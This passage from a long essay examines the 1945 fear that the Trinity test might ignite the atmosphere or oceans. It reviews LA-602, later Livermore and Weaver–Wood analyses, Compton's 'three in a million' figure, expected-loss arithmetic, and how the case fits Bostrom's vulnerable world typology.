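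The air calculation assumed a much larger nitrogen cross-section than LA-602 did, about 10 barns if the geometric value is the 2 barns of 1946. By LA-602's arithmetic, 3.2 barns would be enough for fusion to keep pace with radiation at the worst temperature, 10 MeV, so an unbounded region of the model air would have kept heating itself at that temperature. Around the model bomb, however, the air near the source lost heat by radiation too quickly to sustain the reactions, which stopped after adding at most about 9 megatons. The energy balance could therefore have been wrong by a factor of several without a bomb of this size endangering the atmosphere.

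In the model sea, fusion added about 30 kilotons. The rate at which deuterium nuclei collide grows with the square of their concentration, so Batzel estimated that a 500-megaton explosion in real sea water would have produced some 20,000 times less fusion energy, equivalent to about 1.5 tonnes of TNT.

According to Batzel, the highest temperature that nitrogen fusion could maintain in a fireball that traps its radiation is less than 1.5 thousand electronvolts, or about 17 million kelvin. At that temperature, more than 99 per cent of the energy would be in the radiation. *Don't Fear the Strangelet* calculated nearly the same limit half a century later.

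### Chain reactions that do not spread by heat

LA-602 is mainly about a reaction that spreads by heating the gas. J. R. McNally had suggested that fusion might also spread from particle to particle, as fission does. Before slowing down, a fast product of one reaction would strike another nucleus and release more fast particles, so the surrounding air would not need to be hot. Teller described the original worry to Web of Stories in similar terms, recalling a concern that colliding nitrogen nuclei might produce neutrons, which would carry the reaction through the air.

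In the chain that McNally thought most dangerous, alpha particles turn nitrogen into oxygen-17, and alpha particles striking the oxygen-17 release neutrons. Batzel reported that experimenters had measured both reactions and found no resonance above a quarter of a barn, less than a tenth of what a chain would need. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had put the peaks at about an eighth of a barn, so they may have slightly underestimated them. Ordinary matter also slows the fast particles quickly, and other reactions absorb them.

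Livermore researchers then dropped LA-602's assumption that the nuclei share a common temperature, which fixes how their speeds are distributed. The new calculations allowed any distribution of particle speeds and treated the fastest particles relativistically. Even with the highest reaction rates the researchers considered physically plausible, no chain reaction grew, and fusion released far less energy than had been put in.

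This comes closest to testing the caveat in LA-602 about "some other less simple mode of burning", but it cannot exclude a process that nobody put into the computer. Livermore also had a stake in the answer, since Teller had helped to found the laboratory and Dudley's article attacked the kind of work it did. But its staff had spent more than twenty years trying to make things fuse and would have liked more fuels, so they had strong reasons to notice if nitrogen was one. Batzel wrote that the only fuels they could see any way of using were the very light elements hydrogen, helium, lithium and possibly boron.

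### What ignition would need

Batzel's letter was an internal document, so Bethe's reply was for some time the main answer available to the *Bulletin*'s readers. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a full treatment, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, in a physics journal. Batzel had already cited it as a paper in preparation.

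Weaver and Wood derived the conditions under which a nuclear detonation could travel any distance through a thin layer of fluid around a planet or star. They did this for two kinds of wave, one in which the radiation is trapped and has about the same temperature as the gas, and one in which the gas is much hotter than the radiation. After allowing for chain reactions like McNally's, they concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could carry such a wave "under any circumstances".

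The ocean contains real fusion fuel in the form of deuterium, but only about one in 6,000 of its hydrogen atoms is deuterium. *Don't Fear the Strangelet* also points out that the oxygen nuclei in water, with eight charges each, make the electrons radiate strongly. Weaver and Wood found that an ocean could carry a detonation if one hydrogen atom in 300 were deuterium, about twenty times the real proportion. Deuterium nuclei would then fuse with each other about 400 times as fast as in the real ocean. Even so, starting the detonation would take about 20 million megatons, the energy of 400,000 Tsar Bombas.

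The Livermore model sea of 1975 contained about six times as much deuterium as this hypothetical ocean, but it did not ignite. The two results are compatible because a fuel that can sustain a detonation may still need an enormous explosion to start it, and the explosion in the Livermore model was 40,000 times smaller than the one Weaver and Wood required. For the real oceans, Weaver and Wood concluded that no explosion, however large, would be enough.

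Teller said that the Oak Ridge measurements and Wood's calculations had raised his assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". He did not explain where either number came from, and they are better read as expressions of confidence than as estimates.

### An error on the safe side

None of these checks required redoing the arithmetic of LA-602. In July 2026 djbinder, who wrote *Don't Fear the Strangelet* under that name, tried to reproduce the minimum safety factor of 1.6 with help from Claude 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, and found a mistake.

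Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave a formula relating the temperature of the electrons to that of the nuclei, and plotted the relation as a curve. They used the plotted values to calculate how much energy the air radiates. According to djbinder, the formula is correct, but the curve does not match it. The cause is unknown. Using the correct relation raises the minimum safety factor, which implies that the electrons are hotter than the curve showed and radiate more.

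djbinder then recalculated the safety factor with three versions of the cross-section: a constant 2 barns, the same ceiling with LA-602's approximate allowance for the barrier, and a lower ceiling with a more exact treatment of tunnelling. Each version used two methods of calculating the radiation, one of them a fuller relativistic treatment from 1995. The safety factor stayed above 1 in all six cases, and the more realistic assumptions gave higher values.

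The mistake apparently stood for eighty years, the first twenty-seven because of secrecy. After that, the people best able to find it did not need the curve, because Livermore had its own computer models and Weaver and Wood derived their own conditions. A month after djbinder's correction, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, which goes through LA-602 step by step, still gave the figure as 1.6. Physicists had checked the conclusion several times by other methods, which is the more valuable kind of check, but the original calculation kept circulating with the mistake.

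The error was on the cautious side by accident. The physicists' policy of exaggerating the dangers guided their choice of assumptions, but the curve was drawn wrongly by mistake. A similar mistake could have made the calculated electron temperature and the safety factor too high. With a reported minimum of 1.6, an overstatement of 60 per cent would have been enough to hide a temperature at which air could ignite. Trinity would still have been safe, since the bomb fell short of heating the necessary volume by a factor of more than a million, but the claim that air has no ignition point would have been unfounded.

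An error that makes a dangerous technology seem safe can also go unnoticed more easily than one that makes a safe technology seem dangerous. If the faulty curve had pushed the safety factor below 1, the physicists would surely have rechecked every step until they found out why, but if it had raised the minimum to 3, they would have had little reason to look. The error in LA-602 went unnoticed because it left the safety factor above 1, and it was luck that the correct value was higher still.

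## How certain the scientists were and what risk they would accept

When the physicists tested the first bomb in July 1945, they had an argument on paper and some confidence in it, but no measured cross-section for nitrogen and none of the later computer models. Popular accounts express that confidence as a three in a million chance of destroying the world. The number comes from Arthur Compton, who apparently meant it as the largest risk he would accept. He could have set that limit and still believed that the real risk was zero. Many of the people involved left testimony about how likely they thought ignition was, but almost none besides Compton said what probability would have stopped them.

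### Where "three in a million" comes from

The novelist Pearl S. Buck interviewed Compton for a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes from it. In Buck's paraphrase, Compton said he would not proceed if the chances of vaporizing the earth proved to be "more than approximately three in one million". Buck added that calculation "proved the figures slightly less" and that the project continued.

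Some retellings give the risk as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller than Buck's figure of three in one million. The smaller figure appears in an addendum to Horgan's interview with Bethe and in Horgan's 2023 column. Dudley repeated Buck's figure when he revived the alarm in 1975, and Bethe repeated it in his reply, so Horgan probably swapped the numbers.

The risk limit in Buck's passage may well be genuine, but the reported result of the calculation almost certainly isn't. The main result of LA-602 is a safety factor of 1.6, which is not a probability. To get a probability from it, the physicists would have had to estimate how likely it was that nitrogen had a cross-section above 3.2 barns, and how likely it was that they had left something out. They did not try to estimate either. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent finds no basis in LA-602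 for a risk estimate and cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure.

The result is also oddly close to the limit, only "slightly less" than it. If Compton had fixed a limit and the theorists had then worked out the odds independently, the two numbers could have differed by many powers of ten, so the close match suggests that there was only ever one number.

It is uncertain whether Compton made the statement at all. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, but he may well have retold the story in the words he had already published. Kent argues that Compton probably did make the statement, since it made him look like a gambler with the future of humanity and he never corrected it. Compton's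 silence is weak evidence, because he had only about three years to object before he died in March 1962.

In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the puzzle through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". He had blamed Buck for the mistake in 1976, but in both of his accounts nobody had calculated the figure.

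The most likely explanation is that Compton named a rough personal limit in conversation, fourteen years after the test, and that he or Buck then supplied a calculation to go with it. (The physicist Max Tegmark has since borrowed Compton's name for the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a highly advanced AI.)

### What Bethe and Fermi believed

Bethe rejected the idea of giving odds. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in reply to Dudley. When Horgan asked him in 1991 whether he had been completely certain at the Trinity test, Bethe said yes. His only worry that morning was that the initiator, a component he had helped to design, might fail and make the bomb fizzle.

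Whether air can sustain a fusion reaction is a fixed fact about nature, but people can be more or less sure of it. Anyone who asks about the risk at Trinity wants to know how sure the physicists were entitled to be, and calling ignition "impossible" does not answer that. Bethe's own account shows that his confidence grew in stages. He found ignition "incredibly unlikely" in 1942, and he credited Konopinski's later and "much better" calculations with putting the question to rest. John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tells the shorter, popular version, in which Bethe goes away and comes back an hour later to say "rubbish".

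The historian Alex Wellerstein has become less sure that Bethe's account is complete. In *James B. Conant on Trinity (1945)* (Wellerstein, 2012), he noted that the project's scientists knew ignition was physically impossible and took it less seriously than people later claimed. In 2018 he wrote on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, that it was hard to say how seriously anyone had taken it. In his 2023 comment on Horgan's column, he suspected that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and was playing down both the effort spent on it and the concern that remained in 1945.

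Both sides cite Enrico Fermi, who offered shortly before the test to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe said that Fermi did not believe it could happen and only wanted to relieve the tension. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, was annoyed by the bets. He recalled, in an excerpt from Garrett Graff's oral history posted on Slashdot, that Fermi had also offered odds on whether the fire would destroy the world or only New Mexico. The bets are useless as evidence of what anyone believed, because a person who bet that the world would be destroyed could not have collected even if they were right.

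Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers, draws a much darker conclusion. He discusses the ignition question in a chapter of his book *The Doomsday Machine* and repeats his argument in an interview, *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). According to Ellsberg, Fermi knew that the calculations showed ignition to be extremely unlikely, but thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the calculations left out some important effect and that the atmosphere would burn.

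Ellsberg's 10 per cent figure comes from a less alarming remark. Future and Cosmos' *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018) reproduces it from Ellsberg's book, which takes it from another source. Fermi supposedly said that it would be a miracle if the atmosphere ignited, and that he reckoned "the chance of a miracle to be about ten percent". This sounds like another of his jokes. In the interview, Ellsberg gave the 10 per cent without mentioning the miracle. The remark is second-hand and contradicts Bethe, and if Fermi meant it seriously, he went along with the test while believing it had a one in ten chance of killing everybody. I don't think it is reliable enough for the use Ellsberg makes of it.

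Ellsberg has a better witness in David Hawkins, the project's official historian. Hawkins told him that before the first explosions the theorists never confirmed by calculation that the chance of ignition was zero. Even if they had, he said, the experimentalists would have recognized that the calculations could contain an error or leave something out. Hawkins's own technical history of 1947 also left room for doubt. Nautilus quotes it as saying that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of ignition, but Nuclear Secrecy quotes the lines that follow, which say that the only known way to cause such a catastrophe was "evidently ruled out" while a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the earth remained. This is consistent with what he told Ellsberg, since excluding every known process does not exclude an unknown one.

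### Conant at the flash, Teller's letter and Bridgman's protest

James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, observed the Trinity test from a rise near the base camp, about ten miles from the bomb, lying on his stomach and facing away. In his notes from the next day, which Wellerstein reprints in full, he wrote that he had expected a quick flash, but white light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. He immediately thought that something had gone wrong and that the atmosphere had ignited, a possibility that people had "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier".

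Conant, a chemist, had privately guessed that the bomb would yield 4,400 tons of TNT, and it yielded more than four times as much. Someone who sees a far bigger explosion than he expected will explain it with whatever idea is already in his mind, and the jokes had just put atmospheric ignition there. His notes are therefore good evidence that the idea was still current on the morning of the test, but little evidence of how probable he had thought it the night before.

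Nuclear Secrecy quotes a letter of 31 October 1945 from Teller to Fermi, which answered common questions about the hydrogen bomb. Teller assured Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He thought "the risks were greater when the first atomic bomb was tested", because the physicists then had to extrapolate further from known facts.

This is the closest that Teller, who first raised the question, came to admitting doubt, and he said it within four months of the test. Wellerstein suspects that Teller, who wanted the hydrogen bomb built, exaggerated the old uncertainty to make the new certainty look better. A risk can also be more than negligible and still be tiny. But Teller's later conduct does not fit "not the remotest possibility" very well either. The following year he signed LA-602, which calls for further work, and in 1951,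 according to Wellerstein's comment on Horgan's column, he asked Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles before the first hydrogen bomb test. Breit's group improved the method and reached essentially the same conclusion, which Teller probably expected, though he evidently thought it worth checking.

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later in 1946 for his work on high pressures, raised a different objection. Early that year he learned that the United States planned to explode an atomic bomb under water in the Pacific, in the Operation Crossroads tests, and he wrote to Bethe that this might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics. But he complained that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen in new territory, and that an argument for running "even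 the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider.

According to Nuclear Secrecy, Bridgman did not really expect the world to end. He feared that the public would one day learn how flimsy the case for safety had been, and that the reaction might destroy scientific freedom. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to Groves on 13 March 1946. Bethe's article in the *Bulletin*, which dealt with both air and water, came out two days later and was presumably already in press.

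Wellerstein wonders whether Bridgman's protest also prompted LA-602. If so, and if August is the right date for the report, it came after the underwater test of 25 July, too late to settle anything. More importantly, Bridgman was asking how strong an argument must be before anyone may risk the world on it. Bethe's article and LA-602 both explain why the air and the sea will not burn, but neither addresses his question.

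### Who knew and who decided

Buck's article gives the impression that Compton could have stopped the project. He might have been able to in the summer of 1942, because Oppenheimer reported to him. By 1945 the army ran the project under Groves, and Compton did not control the test. Even if Compton had set himself a limit of three in a million, nothing suggests that anyone else adopted it.

Ellsberg told Wiblin and Harris that there is no evidence that anyone at a high level in Washington heard of a real chance of ignition, however small. He thinks it "as close to certain as we can be" that President Truman did not know. The historian Andrew Rotter recounts that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Truman in April 1945 that the project was perfecting an explosive "great enough to destroy the whole world". Byrnes was describing the power of the weapon, and there is no sign that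 he meant atmospheric ignition.

Ellsberg's claim therefore seems right about the president, though it rests on a lack of records, and officials of a secret project could have discussed the matter without writing it down. The claim is less accurate about senior officials in general, because the idea had reached the top of the project. Conant, who helped set policy for the bomb, clearly knew of it, and Groves had heard Fermi taking bets.

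If the concern never reached the White House, the reason may also have been innocent. Physicists who believed they had ruled out a danger would see little point in reporting it, just as they would not report other discarded hypotheses. But judging that the danger was ruled out was the whole decision, and the people who made it were building the bomb. Kent makes the same complaint about later physics experiments. His *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that society should agree on acceptable limits of risk before an experiment is proposed, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should join the debate.

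Congress asked about ignition only after the bombs had gone off. Ptak (2019) relates that at a 1945 hearing, Senator Richard Russell told Groves that, according to the newspapers, some scientists thought a large number of atomic bombs might turn the world into "a new star". Groves answered brusquely. The fear had therefore reached the public well before Buck's article, although Nautilus describes it as little known until then.

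In Germany a similar worry apparently did reach the head of government. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoir *Inside the Third Reich* that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could control nuclear fission with certainty, or whether the chain reaction might keep going. Heisenberg gave no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star, and sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

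Wiblin and Harris read too much into this when they present Hitler as more cautious than the Americans, and when Wiblin suggests that it was one reason he did not pursue a bomb. As Nautilus explains, the German bomb project lapsed because its scientists doubted that they could deliver a weapon in time to affect the war, and the money went into rockets. Speer had also asked about a different danger, runaway fission, which cannot spread through ordinary air or soil because they contain almost nothing that would sustain it. And Hitler heard of an unresolved question, while the Americans had worked on theirs for three years and believed they had settled it. Hitler was told of a risk and Truman wasn't, but that difference owes at least as much to the state of the physics in each country as to anyone's caution.

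### What a risk of three in a million would cost

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Compton's limit had been the actual risk. Kent measures such risks by expected deaths, the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so

$$3 \times 10^{-6} \times 2.3 \times 10^{9} \approx 6{,}900$$

Nobody would have expected 6,900 people to die. In 999,997 cases out of a million no one would, and in the other three everyone would. The figure only allows a comparison with other ways of losing lives. The Second World War killed some 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day, so 6,900 deaths correspond to about six hours of the war at its average rate. By this measure, a bomb that shortened such a war by a single day would have been worth the risk. (Bostrom imagines a variant in which the physicists find a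 1 per cent risk, which would raise the expected deaths to 23 million.)

Peacetime standards are far stricter. Kent calculated that official policy on radiation hazards would allow a risk of global catastrophe of about $10^{-15}$ a year, even counting only people now alive and making assumptions that favour taking risks. Compton's limit is three billion times as high. But Kent was considering physics experiments that could wait, and in 1942 the Americans thought that waiting might mean losing the war.

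The loss is much greater if future generations count, because extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. Their number depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. The table assumes a constant population of 2.3 billion and an average life of 70 years. It also includes the misquoted version of Compton's figure, to show how much the misquotation matters.

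| Whose lives count | Number of lives | Expected loss at three in a million | Expected loss at one in three million |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive in 1945 | 2.3 billion | 6,900 | 770 |
| Also those of the next 10,000 years | 330 billion | 1 million | 110,000 |
| Also those of the next million years | 33 trillion | 100 million | 11 million |

If humanity survived for another million years, a risk of three in a million would therefore mean a greater expected loss of life than the whole war. Readers who doubt that people who never exist lose anything can reject the lower rows and keep the figure of 6,900 expected deaths. Others may accept those rows but think a million years is too optimistic. If other dangers gave humanity a one in a thousand chance of dying out each year, it could expect to last only about a thousand years, and the expected loss would be about 100,000 lives.

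Compton told Buck that enslavement by the Nazis would be preferable to risking "the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, this rules out any risk, however small. It is consistent with a limit of three in a million only if he regarded anything below that as no real chance.

The limit also implies a comparison between the two disasters. Let $p$ be the probability that the bomb ignites the atmosphere and $q$ the amount by which giving up the bomb would raise the probability of a Nazi victory. If $E$ is the badness of extinction and $V$ the badness of a Nazi victory, the project is worth the risk as long as

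$$p\,E < q\,V$$

At Compton's limit the two sides are equal, so $E/V = q/p$. If defeat was certain without the bomb, $q$ is 1, and extinction is about 330,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. Counting only the people alive at the time, a Nazi victory would then be as bad as 6,900 deaths, which is absurdly low for a regime that murdered millions. Lowering $q$ to one in a hundred raises the figure to 690,000 deaths, which is still far too low. The limit is therefore much stricter than concern for the living alone would require. If we include a million years of future generations and keep $q$ at 1, a Nazi victory would be as bad as 100 million deaths, which is at least believable. If Compton meant what he said, he must have given great weight to the future of mankind, or to something else that extinction would destroy.

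Germany surrendered in May 1945, so giving up the bomb in July could no longer lead to a Nazi victory. That puts $q$ at zero in the same formula, and preventing a Nazi victory could then not justify any risk. Ellsberg likewise argues that Japan's defeat was assured with or without an invasion, so even a one in a million chance of ending all life was unjustifiable. A defender of the test could answer that ending the war with Japan sooner might save enough lives to outweigh a few thousand expected deaths. The lives saved could hardly outweigh 100 million expected deaths, so if the risk had been real, the case for going ahead in July would have depended mainly on whether future generations count.

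## Whether the case fits Bostrom's definition of a hidden technological risk

The story of atmospheric ignition fits Bostrom's definition of a hidden technological risk badly, as he partly admits. He used it to introduce technologies whose developers are badly wrong about how large the risk is, and who therefore can't properly weigh it against the benefits.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and that this is due more to luck than to wise policy.

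The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

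| Type | Nickname | How devastation comes about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful actors have an incentive to use a hugely destructive ability |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, and it adds up |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger that its developers do not intend |

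The definition of Type-0 has four parts: a technology carries a *hidden* risk, and the *default outcome* of discovering the technology is *devastation* that is *inadvertent*.

### What nature would have had to allow

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Atmospheric ignition would have killed everyone, so it meets this part of the definition.

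The Trinity test was not a Type-0 vulnerability, because Bostrom's definition requires devastation to be the default outcome. Air cannot sustain a fusion reaction, so no carelessness at Los Alamos could have ignited the atmosphere. Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball.

Trinity may still have been a risk in another sense. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called it the first man-made existential risk, meaning a threat of extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. He argued that a risk exists whenever people, given what they know, must assign some probability to a disaster, even if it later proves physically impossible. But considering a danger that did not exist, as people did at Trinity, is almost the reverse of missing or dismissing a real one, as happens with a Type-0 technology.

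Bostrom had to alter history to get an example of a hidden technological risk. He cites Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that yielded two and a half times what physicists had predicted because they had overlooked a source of energy. In his imagined history, "Castle Bravissimo", the atmosphere can ignite and this is as easy to overlook as the mistake at Castle Bravo was, so all life on earth ends in 1945.

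A larger nitrogen cross-section would not have been enough for the Trinity test to ignite the atmosphere, because the bomb could not have heated the necessary volume of air. Even a small and comparatively cool fireball would have had to ignite the air, and the physicists would have had to miss this despite overestimating the danger at every doubtful step. Castle Bravissimo illustrates the idea of a hidden technological risk clearly, but it does not describe something that nearly happened.

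### A danger foreseen three years ahead

Teller raised the question of ignition in the summer of 1942, three years before the test. *Don't Worry* traces the more general fear that a nuclear chain reaction could blow up the world to the first years of the twentieth century. The physicists in Castle Bravissimo also know of the danger but get the answer wrong, so the example fits the definition only if "hidden" means "misjudged".

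Bostrom's notes describe the people who set off a Type-0 disaster as "normally responsible actors" who go ahead after "an ordinary amount of scrutiny". This suggests that a risk is hidden if ordinary scrutiny fails to reveal its true size. Trinity is an unusual example because few technologies have had theorists working for three years on whether they might end the world.

Dangers that nobody has thought of may matter more than known ones. In 2002 Bostrom ranked scenarios roughly by how likely they were to cause extinction, and he put "something unforeseen" just above "physics disasters", the category that included ignition and strangelets. He also wrote that the main reason to worry about physics disasters was that scientists keep discovering strange phenomena, so the real danger may be one that nobody has listed.

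Nobody can name a danger that no one has foreseen, but one can imagine people who have failed to foresee one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break up carbon dioxide and take its oxygen. Someone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread from grain to grain across the planet. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry.

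Bostrom uses a planet where a single fire could be catastrophic to show how destruction could be easy without anyone suspecting it. Once the inhabitants understood fire, any malicious person could start one, which would be a Type-1 vulnerability. But if a curious chemist lit the first fire, the disaster would be Type-0, and the danger would have been hidden in a much stronger sense than atmospheric ignition was.

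### Bad luck and failed coordination

Bostrom's doubts about Castle Bravissimo concern the word "inadvertent". He imagines that careful calculations had given a 1 per cent probability of ignition, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait. He adds in a note, "And if 10 years, why not permanently." But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk.

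If rivalry had pushed the Manhattan Project into taking the chance and the air had ignited, nobody would have intended it. Bostrom says this version fits Type-2a, in which powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating, although here the harm is only a possibility.

Bostrom therefore stipulates that "inadvertent" means the disaster came from bad luck and not from a failure of coordination. In a Type-0 case, the key actors would go ahead even if they were adequately coordinated, because they underestimate the harm and so believe the benefits outweigh it.

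To state the stipulation more exactly, let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe as the decision-makers judge it, and $E$ how bad the catastrophe would be. Let $B$ be the benefit of the technology to a world that can coordinate, and $R$ the expected harm that a developer avoids by not leaving the technology to a rival. A coordinated world goes ahead if $pE < B$, while a developer with a rival goes ahead if $pE < B + R$.

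| Expected cost as judged beforehand | Coordinated world | Developer with a rival | If catastrophe follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $pE < B$ | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Bad luck, Type-0 |
| $B < pE < B + R$ | Stops | Goes ahead | Failed coordination, Type-2a |
| $pE > B + R$ | Stops | Stops | Does not arise |

For the wartime bomb, $R$ is the expected harm from a higher chance of Nazi victory. Suppose giving up the bomb would have raised that chance by 50 percentage points. Leaving $B$ aside, a 1 per cent risk of ignition would then be acceptable only to someone who thought a Nazi victory at least one-fiftieth as bad as extinction. Compton would presumably have refused that risk, since his limit was three in a million. Bostrom is right that it is unclear what the leaders would have decided.

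The original Castle Bravissimo, in which the physicists see no real risk, has a similar problem. A nuclear weapon is worth very little to a world that can coordinate, so $B$ is close to zero. Such a world might never have built the bomb, even if it believed ignition to be impossible. The coordination requirement could be read as covering only the Allied leaders, who did coordinate with each other, but it would then exclude almost nothing, because every side in an arms race coordinates internally.

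Germany had surrendered before the test, so the race with Hitler would have been at most a distant cause of a disaster at Trinity. The war with Japan and the expected rivalry with the Soviet Union would still have contributed, and both are also failures of coordination.

### Why strangelets make a cleaner example

Bostrom turns to particle physics for an example that doesn't depend on rivalry. In the scenario that gives Type-0 its nickname, a high-energy experiment produces a strangelet, which converts ordinary matter into strange matter until it has destroyed the planet. People want such experiments mainly for the knowledge, which a coordinated world would also want. In the table's terms, $B$ is substantial and $R$ is small, so a disaster would mostly be bad luck.

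Bostrom concedes in a note that even this case has some coordination problems. The officials who fund science may care more about satisfying curiosity, and less about safety, than the public whose money they spend. Nations also compete for prestige, which may lead them to build more accelerators than they otherwise would. Bostrom thinks these problems matter less here than they did for the bomb.

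Perhaps no example could fit the definition perfectly, because a few people decide about a new technology while everyone bears the risk. It makes more sense to ask how much of the danger would remain if the developers had no rivals and answered to everyone they put at risk. Most of the danger from strangelets would remain, but probably very little of the danger from the wartime bomb would.

However, the new example does not make the risk any more hidden. Physicists have identified strangelets as a danger and published analyses that find the risk negligible. If such an analysis were flawed, as Bostrom worries it could be, this danger too would be misjudged rather than hidden.

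### A vulnerability without villains

In another note, Bostrom treats Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, it might take hundreds of malicious people, each destroying a city, to devastate civilization. With a sufficiently contagious engineered pathogen, one group would be enough. A Type-0 technology can devastate civilization without any ill-intentioned people.

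The comparison leaves out a difference in what the people who cause each disaster know. Someone who sets off a Type-1 disaster knows what the technology does, so the police can look for people with bad intentions. Those who cause a Type-0 disaster don't know the danger and mean no harm, so the police would have to watch respected scientists doing approved work.

Type-0 therefore fits poorly in Bostrom's theory. It is the only one of his four types whose definition does not refer to the semi-anarchic default condition. He stipulates that the key actors would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, so better policing and stronger world government would not by themselves prevent the disaster. When he sums up the causes of vulnerability at the end of the paper, he mentions harmful incentives and destruction that is too easy, but not hidden risks.

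He does say that greater caution could help against Type-0, provided that less careful developers do not rush in after the first careful one. World government would be useful here, because it could make everyone wait. It could also help with what Bostrom and two colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five teams want only good outcomes, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a fatal experiment is safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

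$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

If all five teams had to agree before anyone acted, a disaster would require them all to make the same mistake. In practice they would share methods and data, so their errors would not be independent and requiring agreement would protect them less. A disaster among such teams would combine bad luck in the calculation with a failure to coordinate, even though none of them was hostile to the others.

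### Objections to the urn

Several critics object that inventors do not draw blindly. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković criticises Bostrom for treating technological development as essentially random, and proposes mapping possible technologies so that people can identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. The atomic bomb project supports Ćirković up to a point, since its physicists examined a possible black ball before they drew it. But a map based on mistaken physics would show a Type-0 technology as safe. Mapping also cannot predict distant consequences. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if nuclear war kills billions, quantum mechanics will have been a black ball,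 which nobody could have predicted when physicists developed it.

Nielsen also thinks that the search has a direction, but he is more pessimistic about where it leads. He argues that someone who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous arrangements of matter, while chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. He therefore rejects the argument that chance would already have produced a simple way to destroy the world if one existed. His reasoning is stronger for weapons than for Type-0, because researchers would only come across a Type-0 disaster while looking for something else.

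Another objection is that one invention can reduce the danger from another, as better vaccines would for an engineered pathogen. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that if every black ball has such an antidote, broad and rapid progress reduces the risk, because the antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or soon after it. In Castle Bravissimo, an antidote that arrived after the danger would be too late. The essay allows for such cases and says that only broader progress helps with them, not faster progress.

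Protecting against ignition would have required knowledge, such as a measurement of the nitrogen cross-section, before the first explosion. That measurement came more than six years later. A rule that measurements come before tests would have guaranteed a better order, which doing more research of every kind at once would not have done.

Bostrom's urn also represents technologies as separate balls, although some dangers come from combinations. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* replaces the urn with a robot exploring a landscape that may contain fatal traps. It also adds a fifth type of vulnerability, in which harmless technologies could accumulate until they depend on each other so heavily that one failure brings down the rest. Car makers encountered a small example in 2011, when the Japanese tsunami shut a pigment factory and they learned that all their suppliers of metallic paint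 relied on it.

The collapse Manheim describes would resemble a Type-0 disaster because the danger would be hard to see and nobody would intend it, but no single technology would cause it. Manheim also expects companies to spend too little on resilience because others would bear much of the damage, which is a coordination failure. The collapse belongs closer to Type-2b under Bostrom's stipulation.

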